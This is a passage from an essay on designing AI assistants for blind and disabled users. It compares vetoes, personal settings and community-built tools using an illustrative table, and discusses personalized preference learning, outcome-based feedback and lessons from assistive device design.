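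*Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review of AI tools for making websites accessible, found that many studies tested the tools on the researchers themselves, students or developers. Fewer studies included disabled participants, and those that did typically had small samples.

### Vetoes, settings or separate tools

A company could respond to the dispute over warnings by giving blind people a veto over changes that endanger them, letting each user turn the warnings on or off, or leaving blind people to build their own tool. The table uses the scores from the invented example to compare the first two options, counting an unchanged assistant as 0.

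| Policy | Sighted users (98%) | Blind users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the warnings for everyone | +1 | −10 | +0.78 |
| Keep them for everyone, after a veto | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offer a setting that everyone finds and uses | +1 | 0 | +0.98 |
| Warnings off by default, and half of blind users turn them on | +1 | −5 | +0.88 |
| Warnings on by default, and half of sighted users turn them off | +0.5 | 0 | +0.49 |

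A personal setting serves both groups best if everybody uses it, which is a strong argument for personal settings wherever one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else. But the experiment with the autonomy dial suggested that many people never change a default. If some users won't find the setting, turning the warnings off by default gives the highest average but leaves half the blind users unprotected. A developer who cares more about preventing wrong doses than about avoiding tedium should turn the warnings on by default and accept the lower average.

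Researchers have also studied how software could make such adjustments automatically. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of combining people's preferences is neutral, and that someone with unusual tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for her in all three. Brodkey and colleagues developed an algorithm that learns from everyone but can give different groups different answers. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group got about 93% of the benefit possible under the best single policy for that group, compared with 78% under a standard method that treated everyone alike.

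Their algorithm needs information about which groups a user belongs to, and disclosing a disability carries risks. Some participants in the DisaBench workshops had noticed that answers got worse after they mentioned their disability. A setting called "tell me when you are unsure" avoids this problem because users can choose what they want without saying which groups they belong to. Sighted people reading a label without their glasses could use it too.

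Settings can't protect users from dangers they don't know about. A blind person new to an image describer has no reason to look for a setting that warns about blurred labels. A narrow veto makes more sense here. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* endorses the principle that "algorithms that put a subset of the population at risk should not be deployed". Taken literally, this would block every general model, since each makes some mistakes that are dangerous for somebody. A workable veto might cover only changes that make serious errors more common or harder to detect for a particular group. An organisation of blind people could hold the veto, but it would have to give reasons, since other blind users might find the warnings as tedious as everyone else does.

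Communities can also build their own tools. Disabled people have already made customised versions of ChatGPT without writing code, though *Accessibility Considerations* notes that these tools are unverified and can be hard to find. Modular Pluralism, a more ambitious design, connects a general model to several small models that represent particular communities. *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists it among methods for serving people with different values.

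A community that builds its own tool, as in disability-led design, can decide what the tool is for and when to stop the project, but it usually can't control the general model underneath. Blind developers can instruct a customised chatbot to mention blurred text, but they can't make the model better at recognising it, and a model update might undo their work. Jang and colleagues observe that a disabled person's power to act independently often depends on who controls the infrastructure. If separate tools became the main solution, a company might be under less pressure to fix its ordinary assistant, which most blind people would probably still use.

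The three approaches suit different decisions. Users can choose how much detail a description contains through a setting, and a group with unusual needs may be best served by its own tool. But neither approach justifies leaving a new user without a warning about a dose that may be wrong.

### What carries over from device design

Some practices transfer almost unchanged to general AI systems. Companies can pay disabled people to define what counts as a failure before building a test, as Kim and colleagues did when they let contributors strike out categories. They can let users adjust the assistant and undo what it does. They can also run co-design workshops, although participants may prefer to discuss something other than the chatbot, as those near Delhi did.

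Developers can adapt the home trial for general AI systems. Ko had to eat breakfast with the robot to learn that he didn't want to work at the same time. A rater who sees a chatbot's answer for a minute has no such chance to change her mind. *RLHS* proposes simulating what happens after an answer and asking for feedback on the outcome. The researchers report that models trained this way served users' underlying interests better. But a simulation can include only the consequences its software predicts, so companies would also need to ask real people what happened a week or a month later.

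Fitting a device to one person doesn't tell a company how to set defaults for millions. When Ko told the engineers to automate the robot's model of its surroundings, his choice applied only to him, but a preference that a general model learns from him could change the answers other people get. Tests of a general model also go out of date faster. A prosthetic hand works in much the same way a year after its owner chooses it, while a company may replace a model several times in that time. Someone would have to check the warnings again after each update.

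Exit interviews are also harder, because an AI company often doesn't know which of its users are disabled, while a clinic knows who received its prosthetic arms. The company might try to infer this from users' behaviour. *Accessibility Considerations* cites research that detected disability from mouse movements. Doing this without consent would expose people who had chosen not to disclose a disability. Recruiting former users through disability organisations would take longer, but interviewees would have agreed to take part.
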